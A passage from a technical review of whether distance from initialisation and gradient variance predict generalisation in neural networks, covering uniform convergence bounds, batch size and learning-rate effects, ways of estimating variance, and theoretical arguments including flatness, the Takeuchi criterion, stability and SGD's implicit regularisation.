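Almost all of this distance is harmless. On a new input, the useful part contributes 4y to the output, and the accumulated noise contributes a random amount of typical size 32√(m/N). If N is 1,000 times m, that size is about 1, and the classifier is wrong on fewer than one new input in 10,000.

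Nagarajan and Kolter used this example to argue that the problem lies with uniform convergence, the technique behind most bounds based on distance. A uniform convergence bound limits the difference between training and test error for every classifier in some set at once, and it must do so for nearly every training set that could have occurred. Reversing the sign of the noise in each training input gives a dataset that was just as likely to occur. On that dataset the noise contributes about −32y instead of +32y, so the output is about −28y and the classifier gets every input wrong, even though its test error is tiny. The bound has to cover this case, so it must allow a difference of almost 100%. Nagarajan and Kolter proved that this is true even if the set contains only classifiers that the algorithm would actually produce, all of them with a tiny test error.

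They found similar behaviour in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to distinguish points on two spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. Its test error fell as m^−0.5, but when they moved each training point onto the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified all of them. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn a simple boundary with many small irregularities around the training examples. These irregularities would increase the distance without doing much harm on new data. This seems a plausible explanation of the MNIST results, but the experiments don't establish it. The argument also leaves open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with weight decay.

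### Label noise

Distance separates networks trained on true labels from those trained on corrupted ones when everything else is held fixed. In the MNIST experiment with cross-entropy, Nagarajan and Kolter found that the distance rose with the share of wrong labels, and rose more steeply when the training set was larger. They saw the same pattern when they trained with squared error on two classes of MNIST digits with some labels corrupted. There they stopped training at a loss of 0.1, roughly a tenth of the initial loss, so the networks had not fully memorised the wrong labels.

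Distance doesn't reliably distinguish memorisation from learning when training sets differ in size. If the distance grows as m^0.4, where m is the number of training examples, a network that has learned true labels from 50,000 examples may well have moved further than one that has memorised random labels for 1,000, since the difference in size alone multiplies the distance by almost five. No fixed distance therefore marks the point where memorisation begins. It's also unclear how much of the extra distance seen with wrong labels comes from memorisation itself, because wrong labels usually take more steps to fit and extra steps tend to increase the distance.

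Neyshabur, Li and colleagues also compared networks trained on true and random labels. They divided the networks' margins by their complexity measure, which includes the output weights as well as distance, and the result matched how well the networks generalised. This is evidence for the combined measure, but little evidence about distance on its own.

### Training time and the random walk

*Train longer, generalize better* (Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry, 2017) tracked the distance from initialisation as ResNet44, a convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. Until the learning rate was first lowered, the distance grew roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps. This is much slower than a random walk on flat ground, where the distance from the starting point typically grows as the square root of the number of steps. Going from 100 steps to 10,000 doubles the logarithm but multiplies the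 square root by ten.

To explain this, they compared the weights to a particle wandering over a hilly landscape, where the height at each point is the training loss. The random choice of examples in each minibatch pushes the particle about. Suppose that the typical difference in height between two points a distance r apart grows as r^(α/2), for some constant α. To travel a distance r, the particle then has to cross barriers of about that height. The time it takes to cross a barrier by random pushes grows exponentially with the barrier's height, so

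t ~ exp(r^(α/2)), and therefore r ~ (log t)^(2/α)

Setting α = 2 gives the logarithmic growth they observed and implies that differences in loss should grow in proportion to distance. To check this, they computed the loss at 1,000 random points around an initialisation, going out about as far as training had gone, and found the expected linear growth. This supports the account only weakly, because SGD doesn't move in random directions.

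Logarithmic growth can also arise with no randomness at all. Hoffer and colleagues point to a later proof, by Soudry and others, for logistic regression, a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy. Once such a classifier gets every training example right, its gradient shrinks exponentially as the weights grow. In the simplest case a single weight w follows

dw/dt = e^(−w)

and the solution is w = log t, apart from a constant that soon stops mattering. This argument applies after the classifier has fitted its data, whereas Hoffer and colleagues measured the early phase of training, so it may not explain their curves either.

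More recent measurements suggest that the logarithm is only an approximation. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) trained small fully connected networks on an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents. The weights moved away from initialisation faster than √t at first and more slowly than √t later. They describe the later movement with a power law, t^(1/ν) with ν at least 2, and treat logarithmic growth as a limiting case. A slow power law and a logarithm are hard to tell apart over an ordinary training run. They also fitted the power law to language models and larger image classifiers, but those runs started from pretrained weights.

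### Learning rate, batch size and optimiser

The random part of each SGD step depends on the learning rate η and the batch size M. Averaging M independent gradients divides their variance by M, and multiplying the average by η multiplies its variance by η². Hoffer and colleagues give the covariance of a step as approximately

(η²/M) × the average over all examples of g gᵀ

where g is the gradient of one example, written as a column. The typical size of the random part is therefore proportional to η/√M. They found it to be orders of magnitude larger than the average step, so early in training it accounts for most of the length of each step. To keep it the same when going from a batch of 128 to one of 4,096, one has to multiply the learning rate by √32, or about 5.7.

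*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) measured how fast random movement spreads the weights in networks without activation functions. The maximum rate was roughly proportional to η and to 1/M. This is compatible with the η²/M above if time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. One unit of time then contains 1/η steps, and each adds variance proportional to η²/M, so the total is proportional to η/M.

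Batch size also determines how many steps a network takes. One pass through the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 takes 391 steps with batches of 128 but only 13 with batches of 4,096. After the same number of passes, a network trained with small batches has usually moved much further. *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), a survey, gives the difference as a factor of 3 to 10.

In this comparison, the networks that move further from initialisation generalise better. Hoffer and colleagues' ResNet44 reached a validation accuracy of 92.83% with batches of 128 and 86.10% with batches of 4,096. Raising the learning rate by the square-root rule increased the large-batch accuracy to 89.30%. Computing batch normalisation, which rescales activations using averages over the batch, on small groups of examples then increased it to 90.50%. When they also trained for as many steps as with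 small batches, it reached 93.07%. They suggest that the weights need to travel a long way to reach flat solutions, and that a solution of width r takes about exp(r) steps to find. They describe this argument as informal, and it assumes that flatness helps generalisation. Even without the argument, the accuracy figures are hard to reconcile with the view that a short distance from initialisation predicts good generalisation.

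Distance from initialisation can rise while test error falls, even when all networks are stopped at the same margin. Nagarajan and Kolter trained networks this way on 16,384 MNIST examples, using different batch sizes. Smaller batches gave a larger distance and a slightly lower test error. The generalisation bounds rose by a factor of about 100 as the batches got smaller.

The order of the training examples also affects where a network ends up. In another experiment, Nagarajan and Kolter trained networks from the same initialisation on the same data, shuffled differently. The distance between the resulting solutions grew with the training set size m as fast as their distance from the initialisation. Networks trained on two different samples of data also ended far apart, yet every network on the straight line between them had the same test error. Much of the distance therefore seems to come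 from randomness in training and to have little effect on generalisation.

The optimiser and its learning rate can change the shape of the curve. Zhang and Louis measured D/√m as they enlarged the training set, using bigger convolutional networks. For DenseNet-121 on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, they used the same learning rate with two optimisers. D/√m fell steadily under SGD with momentum, but fell and then rose under Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, trained with Adam, a learning rate of 0.01 gave a smooth decline, while 0.001 gave a long plateau followed by a sudden drop. In each comparison, test accuracy changed in a similar way under both settings. The exponents that Nagarajan and Kolter fitted are therefore specific to their training set-up.

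Distance from initialisation depends on the training recipe as well as on the function the network has learned. A large distance may mean that the network memorised wrong labels, or that it was trained with more data, smaller batches or more steps. Comparing networks by this distance is reasonable when they share a recipe, but risky when a study varies many hyperparameters at once.

The distance may also affect gradient variance. *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) measured gradient noise in language models after moving their weights random distances from initialisation, without training them. The perturbations were twice as large in the output layer, which had moved the most in pretraining runs. The noise grew with distance, and the fitted growth exponent was higher for larger models. The noise may change differently during training, which moves the weights in directions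 that reduce the loss and so tends to make the gradients smaller.

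## Gradient variance: definition and how it is estimated

Computing gradient variance requires the training data but not the initial weights, which are needed to compute the distance from initialisation. The definition of gradient variance leaves open choices that can change the result by large factors.

### From many gradients to one number

Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss on training example i, and let ḡ be the average of these gradients over all m examples. The covariance matrix of the gradients is

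Σ = average over i of (gᵢ − ḡ)(gᵢ − ḡ)ᵀ

Its diagonal contains the variance of each entry of the gradient, and the other positions show how pairs of entries vary together. For a network with a million weights this matrix has 10¹² entries, so researchers usually reduce it to its trace, the sum of the diagonal:

tr(Σ) = average of ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖² = average of ‖gᵢ‖² − ‖ḡ‖²

The trace is the average squared distance between one example's gradient and the mean gradient.

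Suppose a network has two weights and four training examples, with gradients (1,0), (−1,0), (0,1) and (0,−1). Their mean is (0,0) and each lies at distance 1 from it, so the total variance is 1. Any small step that lowers the loss on one example raises it on another. If all four gradients are instead (1,0), the mean is also (1,0), the variance is zero, and a single small step can lower the loss on all four examples.

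However, gradients that all point the same way can also have a variance of 1. For example, the gradients (9,0), (9,0), (11,0) and (11,0) each lie at distance 1 from their mean of (10,0). Doubling every gradient multiplies the variance by four.

Some authors divide the trace by the number of weights. *A Study of Gradient Variance in Deep Learning* (Faghri, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2020) calls the result the average variance. The trace and the average variance rank networks of the same size identically, but can rank a narrow and a wide network in opposite orders.

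### Averaging over a minibatch

A minibatch gradient varies less than the gradient of a single example. If the B examples in a batch are independent draws, their deviations from the mean are unrelated, so the expected squared length of the sum of the deviations is B × tr(Σ). Turning the sum into an average divides its squared length by B², which leaves

variance of the minibatch gradient = tr(Σ) / B

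The four gradients in the first example confirm this for B = 2. Of the 16 equally likely ordered pairs, 4 repeat the same gradient, so their average has squared length 1. Another 4 contain opposite gradients, which average to zero. The remaining 8 contain perpendicular gradients, whose average has squared length ½. The variance is therefore (4 × 1 + 8 × ½)/16 = ½.

Most training software draws each batch without replacement. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, note that the variance is then proportional to 1/B − 1/m instead of 1/B. With m = 50,000 examples and batches of B = 128, this makes the variance about a quarter of one percent smaller.

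The factor of B matters much more when a study compares networks with different batch sizes. If two networks have the same per-example variance, but one is measured on batches of 32 and the other on batches of 128, their minibatch variances will differ by a factor of four. Since smaller batches tend to give better generalisation, this error would make low variance appear to predict worse generalisation. Minibatch variances are comparable with per-example variances only after they are multiplied by their batch size.

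### What Jiang and colleagues measured

Jiang and colleagues computed gradient variance at two points in training. The first was after one epoch, meaning one pass through the training data, and the second was at the end, when the cross-entropy had fallen to about 0.01. Both measures have the form

Var over (x, y) in S of ∇ℓ(f(x), y)

where S is the training set, ℓ the loss, f the network at that point in training and ∇ the gradient with respect to the weights.

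The gradient is a vector, so its variance is a matrix. The paper reduces this matrix to a single number but doesn't specify whether that number is the trace or an average over the weights. The choice could change how networks of different widths rank, because most layers in the widest networks (768 channels per layer) had 16 times as many weights as those in the narrowest (192 channels).

The paper also doesn't give the number of examples used in the estimate, or make clear whether the gradients came from single examples or minibatches. The formula suggests single examples, but the text refers to "SGD gradient noise". Training batch sizes ranged from 32 to 128. Among networks that differed only in batch size, lower final variance went with a smaller gap. This would be surprising if the variance had been estimated at each network's own batch size, because smaller batches give noisier gradients.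 The gradients therefore probably came from single examples or from minibatches of a common size.

Batch normalisation also complicates the estimate because, during training, it makes the output for each image depend on the other images in the batch, so a single image has no gradient of its own. Jiang and colleagues merged the normalisation into the preceding layer's weights as fixed constants before computing any measure. They did this to prevent rescaling of the weights from distorting the measures, but it also gives every image a well-defined gradient.

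### Why variance depends on the loss

Training slows down as the mean gradient approaches zero. The individual gradients needn't be zero at that point, because they can cancel out. With ḡ close to zero, the formula for the trace becomes

tr(Σ) ≈ average of ‖gᵢ‖²

Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the interplay between noise and curvature* that subtracting the mean gradient does not change the covariance matrix where that mean is exactly zero. If the gradients have a mean squared length of 1 and their mean has length 0.1, subtracting the mean leaves a variance of 0.99.

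The approximation requires the mean gradient to be small *relative to the individual gradients*. It fails for a classifier with one weight w whose gradient is −e^(−w) for every example. As w grows, the mean gradient goes to zero, but the variance is always zero because the gradients are identical. Weight decay can also keep the mean loss gradient away from zero, since training then settles where the loss gradient balances the weight decay term. In a large network trained on varied images, most of the gradients probably cancel, so final gradient variance mainly measures the size of the individual gradients.

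With cross-entropy, the gradients get shorter as the network becomes more confident in the correct labels. Let p be the network's predicted probabilities for an example and y a vector with 1 for the correct label and 0 elsewhere. The slope of the loss with respect to the label scores is p − y, so by the chain rule

gᵢ = Jᵢᵀ (pᵢ − yᵢ)

where Jᵢ is the matrix of slopes of the scores with respect to the weights. If the correct label has probability 0.905, the loss is 0.1 and the correct label's entry in p − y is −0.095. If it has probability 0.99, the loss is 0.01 and the entry is −0.01. With J unchanged, and the remaining probability divided among the wrong labels in the same proportions, going from a loss of 0.1 to 0.01 divides the squared gradient length by about 90.

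A network that trained for longer can therefore have a far lower gradient variance because it fits its data more closely, so networks must be compared at equal loss. Jiang and colleagues found that when they stopped training after a fixed number of steps or epochs, cross-entropy alone could predict generalisation well. They chose a loss threshold over an error threshold partly because training error gives no further information once it reaches zero.

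The networks didn't stop training at exactly the same loss, because the stopping rule used an estimate of the loss from 100 random minibatches. If gradient variance is proportional to the square of the loss, a network that stops at 0.012 has 44% more variance than one that stops at 0.010. This problem is bigger for the variance measured after one epoch, because networks that learn at different speeds have very different losses by then.

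Even at equal loss, variance depends on how the loss is distributed among the examples. Suppose one network assigns probability 0.99 to every correct label. Another fits 99% of its examples almost perfectly but assigns probability 0.37 to the correct label on the rest, which gives each of those a loss of 1. Both networks have an average loss of 0.01. But the average of (1 − probability of the correct label)² is about 0.0001 for the first and 0.004 for the second, so if J is similar, the second has about 40 times the mean squared gradient length.

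Variance can also rise as training continues, because J changes too. Faghri and colleagues measured the variance of minibatch gradients in three networks during training. On MNIST it fell throughout, to below 10⁻⁸ per weight, as the loss dropped below 0.005. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet it rose, especially after reductions in the learning rate. They suggest that each example's gradient becomes more distinctive as training goes on. Each curve came from a single run, but the results give reason not to assume that variance tracks the loss.

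### Related statistics

The **gradient noise scale** of McCandlish and colleagues divides the variance by the squared length of the mean gradient:

noise scale = tr(Σ) / ‖ḡ‖²

The simple noise scale is the batch size at which the variance of the minibatch gradient equals the squared length of the mean gradient, ḡ. "An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training" uses it to predict the batch size beyond which larger batches bring little extra progress per step. The full noise scale is tr(HΣ)/(ḡᵀHḡ), where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and Σ is the covariance of the per-example gradients. The simple version assumes that the loss curves equally in every direction, which the paper acknowledges is unrealistic.

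The noise scale can move in the opposite direction to the variance, so evidence about one can't be used as evidence about the other. For example, if the variance falls from 100 to 1 while the squared length of the mean gradient falls from 1 to 0.001, the noise scale rises from 100 to 1,000. McCandlish and colleagues found that the noise scale increased as the loss fell.

The **gradient signal-to-noise ratio** applies to each weight separately. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Why Neural Networks Generalize Well Through GSNR of Parameters*, define it for weight j as

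rⱼ = (mean of gⱼ)² / (variance of gⱼ)

where the mean and variance are over the whole data distribution. A high value means that most examples would move the weight in the same direction. With only one training set of n examples, they estimate the ratio from the average gradient on that set. The square of that average is too large by variance/n on average, so even a weight whose true mean gradient is zero gets an estimated ratio of around 1/n.

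The **trace of the Fisher information** is also an average squared gradient length, but the labels come from the network's own predictions instead of the dataset:

tr(F) = average over x, and over y drawn from the predicted probabilities, of ‖∇ℓ(f(x), y)‖²

When the matrix is computed with the dataset's own labels, it is often called the "empirical Fisher". Thomas and colleagues reject that name because the matrix need not approximate F, even with unlimited data. In their example, a model estimates the mean of some data by minimising half the squared distance to each point. The Fisher matrix is the identity whatever the data, while the gradient covariance is the covariance of the data.

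The difference is large for confident classifiers. Suppose a two-class network assigns probability p to the correct label of each example. The squared gradient length is proportional to (1 − p)² for the true labels, and to p(1 − p) on average for labels drawn from the network's predictions. At p = 0.99, the trace of the Fisher information is 99 times the mean squared gradient length on the true labels.

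**Stiffness** measures the agreement between gradients directly. Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019), in *Stiffness*, start from the effect of a small step of size ε against the gradient of example 1. The loss on example 2 changes by about −ε g₁·g₂, so the step helps both examples when the dot product is positive. They define two averages over pairs of examples:

sign stiffness = average of sign(g₁·g₂)

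cosine stiffness = average of (g₁·g₂) / (‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖)

Neither depends on the length of the gradients. If all gradients have length 1, the variance equals one minus the average cosine, where the average includes each example's pairing with itself. Otherwise this equality can fail, as the gradients from the earlier examples show.

| The four gradients | Variance | Noise scale | Cosine stiffness between different examples |
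|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0), (−1,0), (0,1), (0,−1) | 1 | infinite | −1/3 |
| (1,0) four times | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (9,0), (9,0), (11,0), (11,0) | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |

Despite its name, the **Variance of Gradients** score measures something else. Agarwal, D'souza and Hooker (2020), in *Estimating Example Difficulty using Variance of Gradients*, take the gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels of an image, not the weights. They save this gradient, S, at K checkpoints during training and compute, for each pixel,

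(1/√K) × sum over checkpoints t of (Sₜ − μ)²

where μ is the pixel's average over the checkpoints. Averaging over the pixels gives one number for the image, which they then normalise within its class. The score compares images within one training run, so it can't rank networks by their generalisation gap. Late in training, images with high scores had higher error rates, but in the first three epochs the pattern was the reverse.

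### Cost and sampling error

Training software normally computes only the average gradient of a batch, not the individual gradients needed for the variance. Running each example separately is slow, and storing the gradients for 50,000 examples and a million weights takes about 200 gigabytes at four bytes per number. But the trace of the covariance matrix requires only the mean gradient and the average squared length of the individual gradients, and both can be computed from running totals without storing every gradient.

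For fully connected layers, the squared lengths are cheap. One example's gradient is the product of two vectors, the layer's inputs a and the slopes d of the loss with respect to its outputs, so

‖gᵢ‖² = ‖a‖² × ‖d‖²

According to Faghri and colleagues, this takes on the order of I + O operations per example for a layer with I inputs and O outputs, while backpropagation, the usual way of computing gradients, takes I × O. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, that is about 2,000 operations compared with a million. In a convolutional layer, the gradient is a sum of such products over positions in the image. The squared length of this sum doesn't factorise, so computing it can take as many operations as backpropagation.

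Comparing pairs of gradients appears to take more computation. *Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization* (2020) describes the computation for cosine stiffness as apparently growing with n² for n examples. However, the overall average can be found without comparing each pair. Rescaling each gradient to length 1 and adding them up gives a vector whose squared length is n plus the sum of the cosines over all ordered pairs of different examples. Sign stiffness has no such shortcut. Fort and colleagues computed both versions on fixed subsets of about 500 images for datasets with ten classes.

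A sample of that size can be too small to estimate gradient variance, because a few very large gradients may dominate the estimate. Suppose 1% of the examples account for nearly all the variance. A random sample of 500 contains 5 of them on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.2, so the estimate has a typical error of around 45%. With 10,000 examples, the error is about 10%. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so no single example can dominate their average.

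Jiang and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 experiment five times, and the results are consistent with a noisy estimate of gradient variance. Across the repeats, the standard deviation of the overall rank correlation with the generalisation gap was about 0.03 for final gradient variance and 0.05 for the variance after one epoch, but below 0.01 for all the other complexity measures. Small samples are a plausible cause, although the variance itself may also differ more from one run to the next.

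When several devices train a network together, gradient variance can be estimated at almost no extra cost. Each device computes the gradient of a small batch, and the system then averages these into the gradient of a large batch. McCandlish and colleagues use the fact that the expected squared length for a batch of size B is ‖ḡ‖² + tr(Σ)/B. Two batch sizes give two equations, and solving them gives

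tr(Σ) ≈ (‖g_small‖² − ‖g_big‖²) / (1/B_small − 1/B_big)

For example, if gradients from batches of 32 have an average squared length of 5 and those from batches of 1,024 have 1.125, the variance estimate is 3.875/0.0303, or 128, and the same equations give ‖ḡ‖² = 1. Both estimates are unbiased, but their ratio, the noise scale, is not. McCandlish and colleagues therefore average the two quantities separately over many training steps before dividing. This works for monitoring a run, but it mixes gradients computed at different weights. For a finished network, it is better to keep the weights fixed and average over many batches.

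### Large models

For large language models, most work on gradient noise aims to choose a batch size. In *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale in Transformers*, Gray, Tiwari and colleagues (2024) compute the length of each example's gradient during the normal backward pass. They found that in transformers, the architecture behind most language models, the noise scale of the normalisation layers alone predicted that of the whole network well. Measuring only those layers didn't slow training, and a batch-size schedule guided by the result cut training time by 18%. Their result for the noise scale doesn't imply that the normalisation layers also predict the network's total variance.

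More recent work has moved away from using gradient noise for this purpose. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, notes that developers used the noise scale when training GPT-3, but argues that it rests on strong assumptions. The researchers instead directly measured the critical batch size, roughly the largest batch that doesn't waste training data, for models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The critical batch size grew during training, so they started with small batches and enlarged them over time. With this schedule, the 1-billion-parameter model took 43% fewer steps to reach a slightly lower loss than in its original run.

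*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) cites the same work for the finding that the simplified noise scale can underestimate the critical batch size by orders of magnitude and can follow a different trend during training. The paper treats the noise scale as a useful intuition rather than an exact estimator. The finding is strong evidence against using the simplified noise scale to set batch sizes for language models. It has little bearing on whether tr(Σ) predicts the generalisation gap, because a noise scale can be a poor guide to batch size even when the estimate of tr(Σ) used to compute it is accurate.

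## Why low gradient variance might go with good generalisation

The four main arguments for expecting networks with low gradient variance to generalise well are based on the flatness of the final solution, the stability of training when one example is removed, the bias from SGD's finite steps, and the amount of information the weights contain about the training data. Only the flatness argument is about the final weights alone. The others depend on gradients throughout training, so they give weaker support to a measure computed at the end.

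### Flatness

The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes how sharply the loss curves around the final weights, and its entries are small at a flat solution. According to the flatness argument, the gradient covariance approximates H near a well-fitted solution, so low variance indicates a flat solution. Jiang and colleagues suggested this link when they tested the measure.

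The approximation comes from an identity. With cross-entropy, the loss on an example is −log q, where q is the probability that the network gives to its label. Differentiating twice gives

second derivatives of the loss = g gᵀ − (second derivatives of q) / q

where g is the example's gradient. Now average over labels drawn with the network's own probabilities. The last term becomes the sum of the second derivatives of q over all labels, which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. The average curvature therefore equals the average of g gᵀ, and this is the gradient covariance when the mean gradient is zero.

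The approximation holds only if each label occurs in the data as often as the network predicts. Suppose a two-class network gives probability 0.9 to its preferred label on every example. The curvature of the loss with respect to the difference between the two scores is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If the network is right 90% of the time, the mean squared slope is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9², which is also 0.09. If it is right on every training example, the mean squared slope is only 0.01. The curvature is then nine times the mean squared slope, and this ratio grows with the network's confidence. The approximation is therefore poor for the networks that fit their training data best.

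Thomas and colleagues proved a general version of this condition. The squared difference between H and the average of g gᵀ is at most a constant times the χ² divergence between the true label probabilities and the predicted ones. A single example whose true label gets a tiny predicted probability can make this divergence very large, even if the average loss is low.

They also compared the matrices in practice, using five small architectures, three image datasets, and various learning rates, batch sizes and training set sizes. They shrank the images to 7 × 7 greyscale pixels so that they could compute the matrices exactly. The Hessian and the covariance had little in common at the start of training, but soon became closely aligned. Their scales still differed, with the covariance being larger. This supports one part of the flatness argument, that the gradients vary most in the directions where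 the loss curves most. But no fixed factor converts variance into curvature, so a network with lower variance is not necessarily flatter.

### The Takeuchi information criterion

Thomas and colleagues argue that curvature can't predict the generalisation gap by itself, because it doesn't describe how much one sample of data differs from another. They tested an older statistic that uses both curvature and gradient variance, the Takeuchi information criterion:

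estimated gap = tr(H⁻¹C) / m

Here m is the number of training examples, C is the average of g gᵀ, and both C and H are averages over the true data distribution. The formula comes from estimating how far the minimum would move if the training set were a different sample. The mean gradient would change by a random amount with covariance C/m, and the minimum would shift by about H⁻¹ times that change. This shift raises the loss on new data by ½ tr(H⁻¹C)/m, and it lowers the training loss by the same amount because training fits the weights to the particular sample. The gap between the two losses is therefore tr(H⁻¹C)/m.

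The criterion fits badly with the flatness argument because it divides gradient variance by curvature. For a single weight with C = 4 and m = 1,000, the estimated gap is 0.002 if the curvature is 2 and 0.004 if it is 1, so the flatter solution has the larger estimated gap. If C equals H exactly, which makes the flatness approximation perfect, H⁻¹C is the identity matrix and the estimate is the number of weights divided by m, whatever the variance. In that case, the criterion implies that gradient variance gives no information about the gap.

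In the experiments, the criterion predicted the gap well. Thomas and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 8 to 100 units on 2,000 images from SVHN, and then networks with 70 units on labels that were 0% to 100% random. The criterion followed the gap more closely than the parameter count or the network's sensitivity to input changes did. Across the larger collection of small networks, it was also a much better predictor than the trace of the Hessian. These comparisons were shown in scatter plots, without correlation coefficients. A version that takes less compute, the trace of C divided by the trace of the Fisher information, worked best when the gap was large and overestimated small gaps.

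These results are weak evidence for a measure computed on training data, because Thomas and colleagues computed the matrices on test images. A network that is 99% confident in every prediction but wrong on 12% of test images has a mean squared slope of about 0.118 over the whole test set, which is close to its error rate. Part of the criterion's success may therefore come from test errors entering C directly. H is also hard to invert reliably because most of its eigenvalues are close to zero. Thomas and colleagues discarded eigenvalues below a thousandth of the largest, and found that a lower cut-off sometimes made the estimates very noisy, while a higher one made them far too small.

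*Takeuchi's Information Criteria as Generalization Measures for DNNs Close to NTK Regime* (2026) studies the criterion in networks whose weights move so little during training that they behave almost like linear models. The criterion suits these networks because its derivation assumes that a new sample shifts the minimum only slightly.

### Stability

Removing example i from the training set changes the mean gradient by (gᵢ − ḡ)/(m − 1), up to sign. The average squared length of this change is tr(Σ)/(m − 1)², so when the variance is low, a typical example has little influence on the direction of training. With 50,000 examples, a variance of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, leaving out a typical example changes one full-batch step by about 0.000002. If removing any one example would barely change the trained network, the network's loss on that example should be close to its loss on an unseen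 example, and the generalisation gap should be small.

The argument is weakest when it extends from one update to a whole training run. After the first update, the runs with and without the example have slightly different weights. Where the loss curves downwards, later steps push the weights further apart. With a curvature of −5 and a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies the difference by 1.5, so 35 steps turn a difference of 0.000002 into about 3. The variance is also an average, so it can be low even if a few unusual examples have a large influence.

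Liu and colleagues connected gradient variance to the generalisation gap for a single step of gradient descent. Let g be the average gradient on the training set and g′ the average on a test set of the same size. A small step against g lowers the training loss by η‖g‖² and the test loss by η g·g′. Both averages equal the true mean gradient plus random error, but ‖g‖² includes the square of the training set's own error. The training loss therefore falls further than the test loss, and on average the gap grows by

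η tr(Σ) / m

per step. This supports using variance, but the total gap depends on the sum over all steps, not on the last value alone.

Dividing the expected fall in test loss by the expected fall in training loss gives what Liu and colleagues call the one-step generalisation ratio. It can be written as

ratio = m / (m + noise scale)

where the noise scale is the variance divided by the squared length of the true mean gradient. With 50,000 examples, a noise scale of 1,000 means that 98% of the improvement carries over to new data. With a noise scale of 50,000, only half does.

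The derivation assumes that gradients on the training and test sets follow the same distribution. This is true at initialisation but not once the network has fitted its training data, because the mean gradient is then close to zero on the training set but usually not on new data. To see how much this matters, Liu and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on MNIST with full-batch gradient descent. They used 1,000 to 15,000 examples, randomised the labels with a probability of up to 0.5, and varied the number of channels. Early in training, the predicted ratios nearly matched the measured ones. By epoch 2,500 the predictions were less accurate but still highly correlated with the measurements. On CIFAR-10 the match was imperfect from the start, which they attribute to batch normalisation.

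They also found that the average signal-to-noise ratio of the gradients distinguished learning from memorisation. It rose early in training on true CIFAR labels and stayed high, but remained low on random labels, even though the training loss went to zero in both cases. The rise seems to come from learning features. On a small regression task, the ratio in the output layer rose when the first layer was trained and fell when the first layer's weights were frozen.

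However, all of this evidence supports the ratio rather than low variance at the end of training, when the ratio can be low as well as the variance. *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection* (2026) calls research on the ratio "relatively underexplored" and lists several applications that use the ratio as a heuristic, such as architecture search and knowledge distillation.

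### A penalty that comes from finite steps

SGD may favour weights with low gradient variance even though nothing in the loss rewards it. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derive this preference from the size of the steps. The idea is easiest to follow with only two minibatches per epoch. Let their gradients at the current weights w be g₁ and g₂, and their Hessians H₁ and H₂. After a step on the first batch, the gradient of the second has changed to about g₂ − ηH₂g₁. The two steps together therefore lead to

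w − η(g₁ + g₂) + η²H₂g₁

In the opposite order, the last term is η²H₁g₂. The average over both orders is ½η²(H₂g₁ + H₁g₂), which is ½η² times the gradient of the dot product g₁·g₂. This extra movement increases the agreement between the two batches' gradients.

Smith and colleagues then compare the average result of an epoch with gradient flow, the smooth path that gradient descent would follow with infinitely small steps. To this order of accuracy, SGD follows gradient flow on a modified loss:

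modified loss = training loss + (η/4) × average of ‖minibatch gradient‖²

The average squared length of the minibatch gradients is the squared length of their mean plus their variance. Averaging over all the ways of dividing m examples into batches of size B gives

modified loss = training loss + (η/4) ‖ḡ‖² + [(m − B)/(m − 1)] × (η/4B) × tr(Σ)

When batches are small compared with the dataset, the factor in square brackets is close to 1, so the penalty on gradient variance is proportional to η/B. Doubling the learning rate or halving the batch size doubles the penalty. With full-batch training, B equals m and the penalty disappears.

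The derivation assumes that the learning rate times the number of batches per epoch is small. In the paper's main experiment, with 50,000 images, batches of 32 and the best learning rate of 1/64, this product is about 24. Smith and colleagues call the assumption an extreme approximation and accept that the terms they neglect may matter at practical learning rates. The result also describes the average over possible batch orders, not the path of any single run.

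The experiments nevertheless agree well with the theory. Smith and colleagues trained a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 6,400 epochs with a learning rate of 1/512, and found that adding the penalty to the loss explicitly raised test accuracy. The best coefficient for the penalty was 1/64, the same as the best learning rate without it. The learning rate that gave the highest test accuracy was 16 times the one that gave the highest training accuracy when the penalty was absent, but the two were equal when it was added. Networks trained with larger learning rates also had smaller minibatch gradients at the end of training.

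Of the four arguments, this one gives the best evidence that reducing gradient variance can *cause* better generalisation, because the penalty changed while the learning rate stayed the same. It isn't conclusive, since the penalty also makes the mean gradient smaller. The derivation shows only that SGD is biased towards low variance, and doesn't explain why low variance should help on new data. Smith and colleagues note that the penalty may not help for every model and dataset.

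The penalty is also no help in ranking solutions that fit the training data perfectly. At such a solution every example's gradient is zero, so the penalty is zero however badly the network generalises. The penalty can still affect which solution SGD approaches, and networks that stop at a small positive loss can differ in gradient variance.

### Large learning rates early in training

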